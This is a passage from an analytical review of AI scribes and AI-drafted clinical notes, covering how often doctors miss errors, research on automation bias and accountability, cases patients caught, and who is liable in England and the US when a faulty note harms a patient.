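The argument that clinicians miss omissions more often than false statements is stronger than the measured evidence for it. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion paper to the audit by Fox and colleagues, points out that Biro's physicians caught both kinds of error at roughly the same rate, between a quarter and a third. But the study included only four errors, and the facts missing from the replies were in a short patient message that the physician had to read anyway. An allergy missing from the summary of a three-week stay would probably be harder to notice.

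The dictation data are also mixed. Zhou and colleagues found that doctors' sign-off reduced wrong words by 42%, missing words by 24% and added words by 18%. Doctors do seem to notice wrong words more readily than missing ones, but in these notes added words were no easier to spot than missing ones. These errors involved only a few words, whereas a language model can leave out a whole topic without leaving a damaged sentence for the doctor to notice.

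Automation bias is more common when people have to decide quickly, and it affects even very experienced practitioners, according to *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026), which draws on reviews from many fields. The experiments above don't measure how much worse proofreading gets in a busy clinic, but a doctor who reads 240 words a minute and spends 30 seconds on a 300-word draft can read at most 120 words of it.

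O'Kane and colleagues report that clinicians in simulations took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI draft, as long as the Nabla group in the Lukac trial took to write a whole note without a scribe. Dawood similarly finds that reviewing and editing a draft often takes almost as long as writing the note. Doctors who save a lot of time with a scribe may have better drafts than the clinicians in the simulations did, but many of them probably also check less thoroughly. Dawood has heard talk of using the time that scribes save to see two extra patients a day. If managers do this before anyone has measured how long proper checking takes, checking is the task doctors are most likely to cut.

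### What clinicians do with drafts in real use

In live use, clinicians protect patients from bad AI-drafted replies mainly by not using them. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (2026) found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In the live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and needed to edit nearly all of those they used. Many physicians in Biro's experiment sent faulty drafts unchanged, but they had a draft for each message and a task to finish, whereas a doctor in a clinic can ignore the draft and write a short reply.

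Clinicians avoid many errors by ignoring some drafts. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) describes an automated checker that found 0.27 errors per draft in the replies clinicians used, against 0.69 in the comparison group, or about 60% fewer. But subtle errors of clinical reasoning made up a larger share of the errors in the drafts they used. Some drafts failed to send the patient for urgent care, left out advice on when to seek help, or didn't consider other diagnoses. These are all omissions, so this is better evidence than Biro's that omissions get past clinicians more easily. The checker's figures describe the drafts before editing, and clinicians may have corrected some of the errors before sending.

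AI scribes probably benefit less from this kind of selection. Every visit needs a note, and a doctor who has switched on the scribe will usually start from its draft, even a mediocre one.

Edit counts are also a poor measure of checking because doctors edit for reasons other than accuracy. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine ophthalmologists answered 144 questions about cataract surgery by writing from scratch, editing a model's draft directly, or telling the model what to change. Much of the editing adapted generic answers to local practice or patients' expectations rather than correcting factual errors. Telling the model what to change took less effort than direct editing but introduced new errors, so the doctor has to reread each rewritten version.

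In *Ambient AI in primary care*, 32% of the 141 GPs who used a scribe said errors occurred often or always, and 14% also described the implications as significant to critical. The GPs reported errors most often in consultations with several people (38%), complex histories (35%) and conversations not in English (31%). The survey covers only errors that GPs noticed, so it doesn't measure how many they missed and signed.

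### How many errors get signed?

A simple model connects the error rates of the previous sections with the miss rates of this one:

*Errors signed = drafts × error rate × miss rate*

Suppose a clinic produces 1,000 draft notes, 30% contain a clear error, which is close to what Fox and colleagues found, and doctors miss two-thirds of the faulty drafts, as in Biro's experiment. Then 200 faulty notes (1,000 × 0.30 × 2/3) would enter the record. If doctors missed half, as in the dictated notes, it would be 150. The error and miss rates come from other settings, so these are rough estimates of the number of faulty notes, and many of the errors would never hurt anyone.

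| Scenario | Drafts | Drafts with an error | Missed by the doctor | Faulty notes signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 30% | 67% | 200 |
| Half as many drafts | 500 | 30% | 67% | 100 |
| Half the error rate | 1,000 | 15% | 67% | 100 |
| Half the miss rate | 1,000 | 30% | 33% | 100 |
| Half the error rate, but doctors relax | 1,000 | 15% | 80% | 120 |
| Half the error rate, and nobody checks | 1,000 | 15% | 100% | 150 |

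Halving any one factor halves the result, and halving all three would reduce it to 25. But halving the miss rate takes clinicians' time, which the tool was supposed to save, and dropping half the drafts at random loses half the benefit.

A hospital can do better by choosing which drafts to give up. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 consultations are difficult ones, with an interpreter or several relatives in the room, and 60% of their drafts have an error, compared with 22.5% of drafts for the other 800. The overall error rate is still 30%. If doctors switch the scribe off for the 200 difficult consultations, the number of signed AI notes with an error falls from 200 to 120. Giving up a fifth of the drafts would therefore avoid two-fifths of the signed AI errors, although doctors would make some mistakes in the notes they then had to write.

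A lower error rate requires no extra work from the doctor, but it can make the doctor less watchful. In this example, halving the error rate would leave fewer faulty notes than before even if every doctor stopped checking, because the doctors were catching only a third of them. Reduced watchfulness matters more when doctors check carefully. If they miss only 20% of the 300 faulty drafts, 60 faulty notes get through. If the error rate then halves and the doctors relax until they miss half, the number rises to 75. A hospital that replaces its model with a better one should therefore measure the miss rate again.

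### Errors that patients found

Some patients have found mistakes that a professional had missed. In July 2026 Healthwatch England, the official watchdog for patients, published *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?*, based on an opinion poll and 44 accounts from members of the public. The Guardian covered the cases at the end of August.

In the most striking case, a woman's MRI result was "null demyelination", meaning no sign of the nerve damage that underlies multiple sclerosis. The AI scribe dropped "null", and she received a summary stating that she had demyelination. She worked for the NHS herself, noticed that something was wrong and queried it, and the hospital corrected the record. She called the experience "very traumatising". A patient without medical training might have believed the diagnosis.

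The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (2026) describes two more cases. One scribe replaced a prescribed drug with another that had a similar name, and one summary left out a consultant's instruction that the patient get a repeat prescription for migraine medicine. The article also lists a doctor's supposed advice to continue taking Prozac, but this matches the case Dawood published a year earlier, in which the doctor noticed the error, so it isn't one that only patients caught.

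In an earlier case, a signed error led to a letter to the patient before anyone caught it. Fortune (2025) reported that a healthy man in his mid-twenties received an appointment letter that made him worry he had diabetes. At a routine blood test the next day, a nurse questioned the diagnosis and found the error by asking him, the only independent source in the room. The two of them looked at the AI-generated summaries in his record. He later requested his full records and found that the diagnosis had come from an entry labelled as "generated by Annie AI".

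These cases show that clinicians do miss faulty text in practice, but 44 self-selected accounts can't show how often. Healthwatch England also says it is unclear whether scribes cause more or fewer inaccuracies than clinicians who write their own notes, and one patient told it that a clinic letter was more accurate than earlier ones. Patients are a useful second check because they know things the doctor doesn't, such as whether they have diabetes, but they are much less likely to notice that a letter omits a warning they didn't know they needed.

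Not every patient can get a mistake corrected, either. One patient with a communication disability found that the AI-generated notes in the NHS app matched neither the conversation nor what the patient had meant to say. The patient's speech therapist had already written to the practice twice about these communication needs, apparently without much effect. AI scribes may well make more mistakes with such patients, who also have a harder time convincing a doctor that the note is wrong.

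## Does feeling responsible for a patient lead to better checking?

Clinicians who feel responsible for a patient probably check more carefully, but feeling responsible can't give them time they don't have or facts they never knew. Many people who defend imperfect drafts overlook this. They argue that a designer can release a tool that makes mistakes because doctors care about their patients, know they may be blamed for a bad note, and will therefore correct whatever matters. A senior doctor interviewed for *Clinician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes in the Intensive Care Unit* (July 2026) hoped that a scribe "reviewed by a doctor might actually lead to more accurate documentation".

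That hope is reasonable. A scribe can record details that a tired doctor forgets, and the doctor knows things that the microphone didn't pick up, so the two together could do better than either alone. But the argument depends on four premises:

- Motive: the doctor wants the note to be right, not just finished.
- Time: the doctor has long enough to read it properly.
- Independent knowledge: the doctor knows what happened from some source other than the draft.
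- Errors that show: the mistake looks wrong to someone with that knowledge.

All four conditions have to hold for the same error. For example, a doctor who cares about the patient and has plenty of time still can't restore a missing allergy if they never heard about it and nobody recorded it.

Some errors in AI-drafted notes are obvious to any clinician, and others only to someone who was at the visit. *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era* (Atiku and Olakotan, 2026) analysed 484 Reddit comments from forums for clinicians and other health workers. One commenter's draft listed Kyleena, a contraceptive device for the womb, as a new medication for a 77-year-old man who was actually taking Kerendia, a kidney drug. Another commenter had seen a woman after an orthopaedic admission, along with her husband, who had recently had a gut bleed. The draft attributed his bleed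 to her. It "all sounded reasonable", the commenter wrote, and a colleague who hadn't met the couple would have had no reason to doubt it.

### Does accountability reduce automation bias?

Much of the research on motivation comes from flight simulators. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students tracked a target, watched gauges and followed their position on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong and that the other instruments were always right.

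On six occasions the aid failed to announce an event. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these events, compared with 0.18 for those without it. On six other occasions the aid gave a wrong instruction, and students followed it 3.92 times on average, although the correct information was on the same screen. They did so even though they underestimated the aid's accuracy, thinking it gave correct directions about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Students with the aid still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.68 without it, so a tool can improve overall performance while making people worse at noticing the events it misses.

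In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students in a flight simulation missed fewer events and followed bad advice less often when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* found something similar with 52 students identifying targets in simulated combat. Students with a less reliable aid made more errors, but the difference disappeared when the researchers held students accountable.

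These results support the hopeful argument, but they may not carry over to a hospital. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only these two experiments on accountability and automation, and notes that the researcher was present as an authority figure in both. Nobody knew how long the effect would last. Wilkins then had 40 people play a simulation with an automated partner and told half of them that an interview would follow. Those expecting an interview played differently from the others but did not feel significantly better prepared to justify their decisions. Wilkins calls the results inconclusive.

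A doctor who signs notes in the evening is usually alone, and probably no one will ask about those notes, even years later. Wilkins cites a review by Lerner and Tetlock which found that accountability usually works best when people know before they decide that they will answer to someone whose views they don't know. A hospital could get closer to those conditions by telling doctors that a colleague will review a few randomly chosen notes with them every month.

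Professional pilots are a better comparison for doctors than students are. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put pilots through simulated flights and found that accountability imposed by the researchers made no significant difference. But pilots who reported feeling accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors.

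This may be the best evidence for the hopeful argument, which relies on felt responsibility. But it is only a correlation that the researchers found after the experiment. Careful pilots may both feel more accountable and check more, without the feeling causing the checking. A hospital also can't make people feel responsible by ordering them to. Most doctors presumably already know that they are accountable for their notes, so a reminder beside the sign-off button would probably add little.

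An experiment outside medicine also suggests that such reminders have little effect. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked people to choose job applicants with the help of an AI system. One group received general information about the system, another learned that it could make errors, and a third learned that they were responsible for the decision. Only the warning about errors led to more checking. Participants who checked more also chose more suitable applicants.

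A general warning may not be enough either, since Skitka's students were warned and still followed most of the bad instructions. Telling a doctor that this scribe tends to leave out allergies would at least direct their attention to the right place. But *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports that training, prompts to verify and other attempts to counter the bias have had little success so far. It also describes people who opened the information they needed to spot an error and still got it wrong, which researchers call "looking-but-not-seeing". So a doctor may be motivated to open the transcript and still not notice what is in it.

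What people are accountable for also matters. The students in the 2000 experiment were accountable for accuracy or overall performance. Doctors are accountable for accuracy in principle, but their managers may count visits and unfinished notes every week. One of the Reddit commenters complained that any system that rewards productivity discourages proofreading. A doctor under that pressure can feel very responsible for patients and still decide that seeing the next one matters more than checking the last one's note.

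### Whose note is it?

Being accountable for a note also affects what clinicians change in it. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reports interviews from early 2026 with 30 clinicians who used the AI scribe Abridge at the University of California, Irvine. Seventeen mentioned correcting factual, transcription or attribution errors, 25 mentioned edits for billing, legal protection or properly supported conclusions, and 26 mentioned making the note more professional or quicker to read.

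The interviewers had shown the clinicians examples of each kind of edit, so the counts don't measure how clinicians divide their time. The categories also overlap. One clinician would say "possibly" and find that the draft stated the diagnosis as definite. Restoring the doubt protects the doctor in court and also stops a colleague from treating a guess as a fact. A list of every treatment option discussed, added to justify the bill, does little for the patient. Being responsible for the note makes doctors edit it, but partly to protect themselves legally and to satisfy the insurer.

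Recent studies suggest that clinicians feel answerable for AI-drafted notes but often don't feel that they wrote them. A Reddit commenter reread their AI-drafted notes and found nothing wrong, but wrote that "they sound nothing like me" and worried about having missed an error. *Listening to the note*, by Van Tiem, Cramer and Iverson, concludes from clinicians' accounts that AI scribes change how clinicians express their voice and expertise, and create new work in fitting the text to its readers. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, a September 2026 study of emergency departments, describes the clinician's new role as "a reviewer, editor, and legal signatory".

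Most patients (64.1%) in *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* still held physicians accountable for medical errors linked to an AI scribe, while 24.3% held the vendor accountable and 10.7% the hospital. One clinician whose online post appears in *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures* (August 2026) was less sure, asking whether the fault lay with the person who reviewed the note too quickly or with the developer. Another reported reviewing and correcting every note.

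None of these studies measured whether clinicians who feel like authors catch more errors. They plausibly do, because a sentence they would never have written stands out among their own, but not in a draft where every sentence sounds like someone else's. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* reports that clinicians in the Gold Coast trial in Australia accepted an average of 58% of scribe outputs unchanged. Some may have read every word and found nothing to correct, but we can't tell from this figure how many did.

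### Patient ownership, and the patient met that morning

Medical teachers call this sense of responsibility "patient ownership", and many worry that shorter working hours and more handovers erode it. For *Understanding ownership of patient care*, 225 teaching doctors and 131 trainees in internal medicine and psychiatry explained what they meant by the term. Their answers included following things through, knowing the patient and the attitude that "the buck stops here". Teachers and trainees viewed shift work and handovers differently. In *Exploring the evolving concept of 'patient ownership'*, Masson, Snell and colleagues (2019) interviewed 18 trainees and 12 senior doctors at a centre where a separate team covered the nights, and identified personal concern as a key feature of ownership.

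Long hours don't clearly make trainees feel more responsible for their patients. *Association between residents’ work hours and patient care ownership* surveyed 1,836 trainees in Japan. Those who worked 70 to 90 hours a week scored higher on an ownership scale than those who worked 60 to 70, but the difference was in assertiveness and in being the person others go to. Sense of ownership and diligence, the two parts of the scale most relevant to proofreading, showed no clear trend. The answers were self-reported, and the study didn't test whether trainees with higher scores check notes more carefully.

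Definitions of ownership are more useful here than ownership scores, because doctors count knowing the patient as part of ownership. A doctor can care about a patient within minutes of meeting them, but learning a three-week history takes longer.

| Premise | Doctor who held the consultation | Doctor who discharges a patient met that morning |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Usually strong, as the patient may well come back to them | Often sincere, but other people made most of the decisions |
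| Time | A minute or two for a short note | Minutes for a summary of days or weeks |
| Independent knowledge | Memory of the conversation, if they check soon afterwards | The handover, the morning's conversation and a record that the model has also read |
| Errors that show | The wrong knee, an examination that never happened | Contradictions and impossible values, but few plausible errors |

An example with invented numbers shows why extra motivation helps so little when knowledge is missing. Suppose that, for a given error, the doctor who held the consultation has a 90% chance of being motivated to check, 70% of having the time, 80% of knowing the relevant fact and 70% of noticing the mistake. If these chances are independent, the doctor catches:

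*0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 35%*

Perfect motivation would raise this to 39%. Suppose the discharging doctor has only a 30% chance of knowing the fact. That doctor catches 13% of errors, and would catch 15% with perfect motivation. The example somewhat understates the value of motivation because the factors affect each other. A motivated doctor may stay late or phone a colleague, for instance. The discharging doctor can also ask the patient, who knows which tablets they take at home. But a hospital would gain more by having someone who treated the patient all week check the summary.

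### What happens when two people check

One possible remedy is to add another checker, as hospitals have done for decades by having two nurses check certain drugs before giving them. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic comparison that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medications with one checker and 2.12 with two. This is a 29% reduction, or about one error prevented per 1,160 double-checks. The researchers who made the comparison doubted that such a small effect mattered clinically.

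More recent evidence is no clearer. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* reports that double-checking reduced the risk of an omitted dose by 30%. But it cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that two checkers make fewer errors than one. Most of the comparative studies in that review didn't establish whether the second nurse had checked independently.

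The main difficulty with double-checking is keeping the second check independent of the first. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review from April 2026, describes checks ranging from separate verification to "primed" confirmation, where the second nurse already knows what the first one found. Two signatures on a form don't show which kind took place. Double-checking can also diffuse responsibility, since each nurse may take less care knowing that the other also checks.

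When a doctor checks an AI draft, the check is primed because they see the model's answer before writing their own. Responsibility can also diffuse. The designer may take less care because a doctor will read the draft, and the doctor may take less care because the hospital has approved the tool. A senior doctor's countersignature on a trainee's AI-drafted summary may therefore add little if the senior reads only the summary. Kupfer and colleagues recount that in flight simulations, two-person crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone.

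Doctors can check a draft more independently if they settle on the facts before reading it. Some clinicians in Irvine already summarise the visit aloud at the end, problem by problem, so that the AI scribe picks up the plan. This also commits the doctor to a plan before they read the draft and gives the patient a chance to object. It works less well if the doctor switches to medical jargon to help the software and the patient stops following.

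### Is writing the note part of thinking?

A doctor's independent knowledge of a patient may depend partly on writing the notes. To write an assessment, a doctor has to decide what matters, and may notice while writing that the diagnosis doesn't explain the fever. One Reddit commenter feared that with an AI listening they would "check out" of turning what the patient had told them into relevant information. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that clinicians who use scribes may remember less about their patients than if they had written the notes themselves, because people remember information better when they produce it than when they only read it (the generation effect). If so, the tool would gradually weaken the memory that clinicians rely on to check its notes.

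But much note-writing involves little thought, especially when doctors reuse yesterday's text. In the emergency department study, the same clinicians relied less on copied text when they used the AI scribe. A doctor who doesn't have to type may also think more clearly while the patient is talking. In *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology*, clinicians were more likely to be able to record as much detail as they wanted, and a detailed note can make up for what the doctor has forgotten by the next visit. Whether the gain outweighs the loss probably depends on the part of the note, because taking down a history is mostly transcription and sorting, while most of the reasoning is in the assessment and plan.

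Trainees have more to lose from relying on model-written drafts than experienced doctors, who have already learned how to build an assessment. A trainee who starts with finished drafts may get little practice, and a supervisor who reads a fluent assessment can't tell whether the trainee reasoned it out or just accepted it. Discharge summaries are a particular concern because junior doctors learn how a hospital stay fits together by writing them.

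The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from another field. Sánchez describes a study of doctors who had routinely used AI to find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% before the period of routine use to 22.4% after it. Sánchez treats this as a possible sign of lost skill, not proof, because it comes from one before-and-after comparison and other things may also have changed. Spotting a growth on a screen is also very different from composing a clinical argument.

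A training hospital doesn't need better evidence to take a sensible precaution that has little downside. It can let the scribe draft the history and have trainees write the assessment and plan before they see the model's version. The hospital might not lose much time, because clinicians on the forums that Atiku and Olakotan studied tended to find AI drafts useful for the history and poor for the assessment and plan.

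### The moral crumple zone

If the premises are false, the doctor still gets the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the person closest to an automated system takes the blame for its failure, even if they had little control over what happened, and this protects the system and its makers.

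In *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'*, Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025) apply a similar idea to medicine. They warn that companies that simply add a clinician as the last checkpoint could turn clinicians into "liability sinks", by analogy with the heat sinks that draw heat away from computer chips. Their project ran mock consultations in which doctors used tools that offered information or recommended treatment. The doctors and the actors who played patients agreed that the clinician would be liable whatever happened. The foundation of the Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors against claims, funded the work, which may explain its sympathy for clinicians.

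A doctor reviewing a draft note has much more control than a pilot whose autopilot fails in bad weather, so it is fairer to hold the doctor responsible. The doctor can change any sentence, discard the draft or leave the AI scribe switched off. Long before AI scribes existed, doctors had to read and sign letters typed by secretaries, and few people thought that unfair. Patients also need someone to answer for what their notes say, and a doctor who signs a note without reading it deserves some of the blame for its errors.

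That reply works well for a short note on a consultation the doctor has just held, but is much weaker for a summary of a long stay. The discharging doctor can change the wording, but this helps little if they can't tell which parts are wrong. They also didn't choose which documents the model received, can't change its error rate and may have no say in how many patients they discharge in a morning.

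Unfair blame could still make doctors more careful, so Elish's objection doesn't refute the argument that feeling responsible leads to better checking. But blaming the doctor takes pressure off people who could prevent the error more easily. For example, the scribe in Fox and colleagues' audit kept leaving out the working diagnosis. Its vendor could perhaps correct this once for everybody, while doctors would have to catch it one note at a time. The argument also relies on doctors feeling responsible, and Cummings warns in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that computer systems can diminish users' sense of moral agency and responsibility, and so erode accountability.

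### When can felt responsibility replace a technical safeguard?

A designer can rely on the signer's sense of responsibility to catch an error if the signer would recognise it from their own knowledge in the time they have. For example, a doctor who reads a short note straight after the visit will usually notice that it names the wrong knee, so the designer could reasonably leave out a separate alert for that mistake and spend the effort elsewhere. The doctor may miss the same mistake when reading the note at the end of a day with 25 patients.

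Feeling responsible for a patient can't replace safeguards that supply information the doctor lacks. A doctor checking a draft summary of a stay they didn't witness needs source links to trace its claims, and some other way to find results it leaves out. Feeling responsible also can't replace safeguards against errors that look normal but could cause serious harm, such as a missing allergy, because even the doctor who held the consultation can overlook them. A compulsory allergy field that stays marked "unknown" until someone fills it in takes only a few seconds to complete.

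Technical safeguards can also lead doctors to check less carefully themselves. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* warns that decision support meant as an extra safeguard can end up replacing the clinician's own checking. A green "verified" badge on a draft could have the same effect, because it gives the doctor a reason to stop reading. A prompt that names the uncertain fact and asks the doctor to confirm it with the patient gives the doctor a specific check to do.

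## Who is liable when a wrong note harms a patient?

The easiest person to sue is the doctor who signed the note, although a hospital that employs the doctor usually pays. A claim against the software's supplier is much harder to win. How a court would treat an AI-drafted note is still partly guesswork. In September 2026, *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* (Brady, 2026) reported no public malpractice cases tied to AI scribes. Bill Satterwhite, a doctor and lawyer quoted there, warned that this "doesn't mean there are zero".

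An invented case helps show how the existing rules would apply. A rheumatologist tells a patient with arthritis to take 15 mg of methotrexate once a week. The scribe drafts a letter that says "15 mg once a day", and the rheumatologist signs it without noticing the error. A month later the patient breaks a hip, and a junior doctor at another hospital prescribes the daily dose from the letter. Daily methotrexate can destroy the bone marrow, and the patient spends three weeks in intensive care with an infection.

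### Suing in England

The patient could sue the rheumatologist for negligence. They would have to prove that the rheumatologist owed them a duty of care, fell below the required standard, and caused the injury. The duty is obvious. English courts judge the standard by whether a responsible body of medical opinion would accept what the doctor did, which is known as the Bolam test after a 1957 case. Few rheumatologists would defend signing a letter with a daily dose of methotrexate.

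A doctor who overlooked a fact missing from a long discharge summary would be easier to defend, because colleagues could testify that nobody rereads two weeks of notes line by line. Studies in which most doctors missed an error wouldn't settle whether the doctor was liable, because the test is what competent doctors consider acceptable, not how often they make mistakes.

The rheumatologist's lawyers would also blame the junior doctor, who should have known that arthritis patients take methotrexate weekly. This probably wouldn't clear the rheumatologist, because doctors write letters so that colleagues can act on them. A court could hold both doctors liable and divide the damages between them.

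If the rheumatologist was negligent, the hospital that employs them has to pay under vicarious liability, which makes employers answer for wrongs their staff commit at work. This still requires a finding that the individual doctor was at fault, as Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) explain in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*. The hospital can also be liable for its own failures, such as not training its staff to use the scribe.

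A hospital may also have a "non-delegable" duty, which it keeps even when it gives the work to somebody else. NHS England, quoted in Pulse, a magazine for GPs, says liability for AI products in the NHS "remains complex and largely uncharted". It adds that a non-delegable duty could fall on the hospital or practice if nobody can establish which party is liable. A patient who can't prove whether the mistake came from the doctor or the scribe might therefore still be able to sue the hospital or practice.

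The patient could try suing the supplier under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which makes producers pay for injuries from defective products even if they weren't careless. But Lawton and colleagues describe several obstacles. Software supplied without hardware doesn't appear to count as a product under the Act. Courts judge whether a product was defective at the time of supply, which works less well for software that changes every month than for products that stay the same. Producers can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The patient could sue the supplier for ordinary negligence instead, but would then need expensive experts to show what the supplier did wrong.

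The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms to Parliament, agrees that the Act is out of date, calling it "no longer fit for purpose" in its *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025). In October 2026 it opened a consultation on the provisional proposals in its *Product liability*.

| Question | 1987 Act | Provisional proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Does software count as a product? | Apparently not without hardware | Yes, including AI systems and downloads |
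| Who has to prove the defect? | The patient | The patient, but courts could presume a defect when proof is exceptionally difficult, unless the producer disproves it |
| What if the product changes after supply? | Courts look at the time of supply | Clearer rules on liability, and a new final deadline for claims after a substantial change by the producer |
| Which defences can the producer use? | Several, including the limits of scientific knowledge | The same ones, updated for digital products |

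The consultation runs until 14 January 2027, and the Commission expects to publish its final report late that year. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to implement the EU's own reform, according to Arnold & Porter's *Is change on the horizon for the UK product liability regime?*, but since Brexit that reform doesn't change English law.

Reform would still not settle whether an AI scribe is defective when its draft contains an error. Suppliers tell doctors to check every draft, so a supplier could argue that a draft with a wrong dose isn't defective, because nobody is entitled to expect an unchecked draft to be right. The patient could reply that a product which regularly turns "week" into "day" is unsafe even if doctors are told to check its drafts. No English court has decided this, and the answer may matter more to suppliers than whether software counts as a product.

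### Suing in the United States

American malpractice law varies by state, but patients generally have to prove the same things. Courts have already held that doctors have a duty to keep competent records and that a faulty record can cause harm, such as surgery on the wrong part of the body, as Unutzer explains in *Malpractice Risks Associated with AI Generated Clinical Notes*. Medicare also requires the person responsible for the patient's care to review and sign each entry. The rheumatologist would therefore struggle to blame the software for the letter.

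Unutzer considers the risk of liability low for any single note, because the software has to make a serious error, the doctor has to miss it, and the error has to harm someone. But the risk adds up over many thousands of notes, and it is higher when the next clinician doesn't know the patient and relies on the record, like the junior doctor in the example.

Many American doctors are not employees of the hospital where they work, so the hospital may not be vicariously liable for their mistakes. The patient might then have to prove that the hospital itself was careless, perhaps in how it chose or monitored the scribe.

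Claims against suppliers are the hardest to predict. David Simon, a law professor quoted by Medical Economics (2025), sees "just a lot of unknowns" from the manufacturer to the doctor. Even Reed Smith, a law firm that defends companies, concedes in *AI Enters the Exam Room* that disclaimers alone may not settle who is liable for a tool that gives health information directly to consumers. An AI scribe's supplier is in a stronger position because a trained professional has to approve the text before anyone uses it.

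*Transcription error results in medication dose that is fatal*, by Rubin, Russell and Cohn, describes the closest precedent, which involves human typists. A doctor at an Alabama hospital dictated a discharge summary for a 59-year-old woman who needed 8 units of insulin. The hospital used an American transcription company, which had passed the work to two firms in India, and the summary came back with 80 units. The records department was still scanning the original medication form, so a nurse copied the dose from the unsigned summary onto an order that carried the doctor's signature. A rehabilitation facility gave the woman 80 units, and she died.

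In 2012 a jury found the hospital and the transcription companies negligent and awarded $140 million to the family of a patient who had died. The hospital had saved two cents per line by outsourcing the typing. The hospital called the verdict excessive and planned to appeal, according to the Associated Press' *Ala. hospital must pay $140M in ex-patient's death* (2012). The woman's doctor and the rehabilitation facility were not blamed, according to a law firm's *Transcription Outsourcing Leads to Woman's Death, $140M Settlement*.

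So a company that prepares medical text can be liable for a wrong dose, at least if its accuracy standards are lower than a hospital would expect. But the Alabama doctor had never reviewed or signed the summary, whereas a doctor using an AI scribe normally signs the text before anyone else sees it. The rheumatologist would therefore be more likely to be held liable than the Alabama doctor, and the supplier less likely than the typists.

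### How liability collects at the doctor

The "liability sink" argument, as Lawton and colleagues set it out in 2024, is mainly about decision support, meaning software that recommends a diagnosis or treatment. It goes as follows:

1. The software recommends a treatment, such as starting insulin. The clinician can accept it or make their own decision, but may not know, for instance, that the software is less accurate for some ethnic groups.
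2. NHS guidance leaves the final decision to the clinician, who may have to answer for it in court.
3. If the patient comes to harm, their lawyers choose the claim that is easiest to prove. A negligence claim against the clinician needs less evidence than a claim against the developer, and the clinician's employer can afford to pay.
4. The clinician can ask the developer for a contribution under a 1978 Act, but has to prove that the developer is also liable for the harm. This brings back all the difficulties of suing a software company, and the developer's contract may rule out such claims anyway.
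5. The clinician therefore keeps the liability for a system they had little control over. Some clinicians will respond by switching it off.

In their 2025 white paper, Lawton and colleagues recommend that hospitals use only tools that give clinicians information, such as risk figures, and not tools that recommend a treatment, until Parliament has reformed product liability. In the mock consultations described earlier, clinicians generally preferred the version that showed figures without a recommendation. After the reform, clinicians would share liability with developers and the organisations that deploy the software, which Lawton and colleagues call "Clinician responsibility plus". Companies would also have to train clinicians and explain what a tool was designed for and where it is likely to fail.

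The distinction between information and recommendations is much less useful for documentation. An AI scribe's letter is information, so the white paper's rule would allow it, but a wrong methotrexate dose can kill a patient whether the software presents it as fact or as advice. As with moral blame, the argument about control is weaker for a short letter than for a summary of a long stay. The legal steps apply to both, because the doctor is the easier target for a claim in either case.

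*The Burden of Reviewing LLM-Generated Content* (Ohde, Rost and Overgaard, 2025) argues that proofreading clinical documentation makes physicians accountable for text they did not write. This isn't a very strong legal objection, because negligence depends on what a competent doctor would have noticed, not on who chose the words. It is a stronger objection to the amount of text. If an AI scribe turns a ten-line note into thirty lines, the doctor has to answer for twenty lines they might not have thought worth writing.

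### What doctors are told, and what contracts leave out

Organisations that defend doctors against claims advise them to treat an AI-drafted note as their own. Medical Protection's *AI scribe tools could be a gamechanger* (2026) tells doctors that they are responsible for making sure notes accurately reflect the consultation and don't omit potentially relevant information. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* tells clinicians that they are professionally responsible for any information an AI scribe collects for them. The General Medical Council's duty to keep clear records applies however the doctor produces them.

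The advice on omissions is sound, but doctors will find it hard to follow because, as the evidence on checking showed, a full search for missing facts would take more time than the scribe saves. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, 16% of the GPs who used a scribe corrected a tenth or less of their drafts, while 41% corrected nearly all of them. Half were slightly concerned about the medicolegal risk.

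American insurers assign more of the work to organisations. The Doctors Company's *AI Scribe Risk Mitigation Checklist for Practices and Clinicians* has separate sections for organisational and individual responsibilities. NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* advises matching oversight to the level of risk, which depends on how likely an error is, whether someone could catch it, how much harm it could do, and how easily an injured patient could win compensation. By this standard, a medication list that another hospital will act on tomorrow needs closer supervision than a note that the same doctor will reread in six months.

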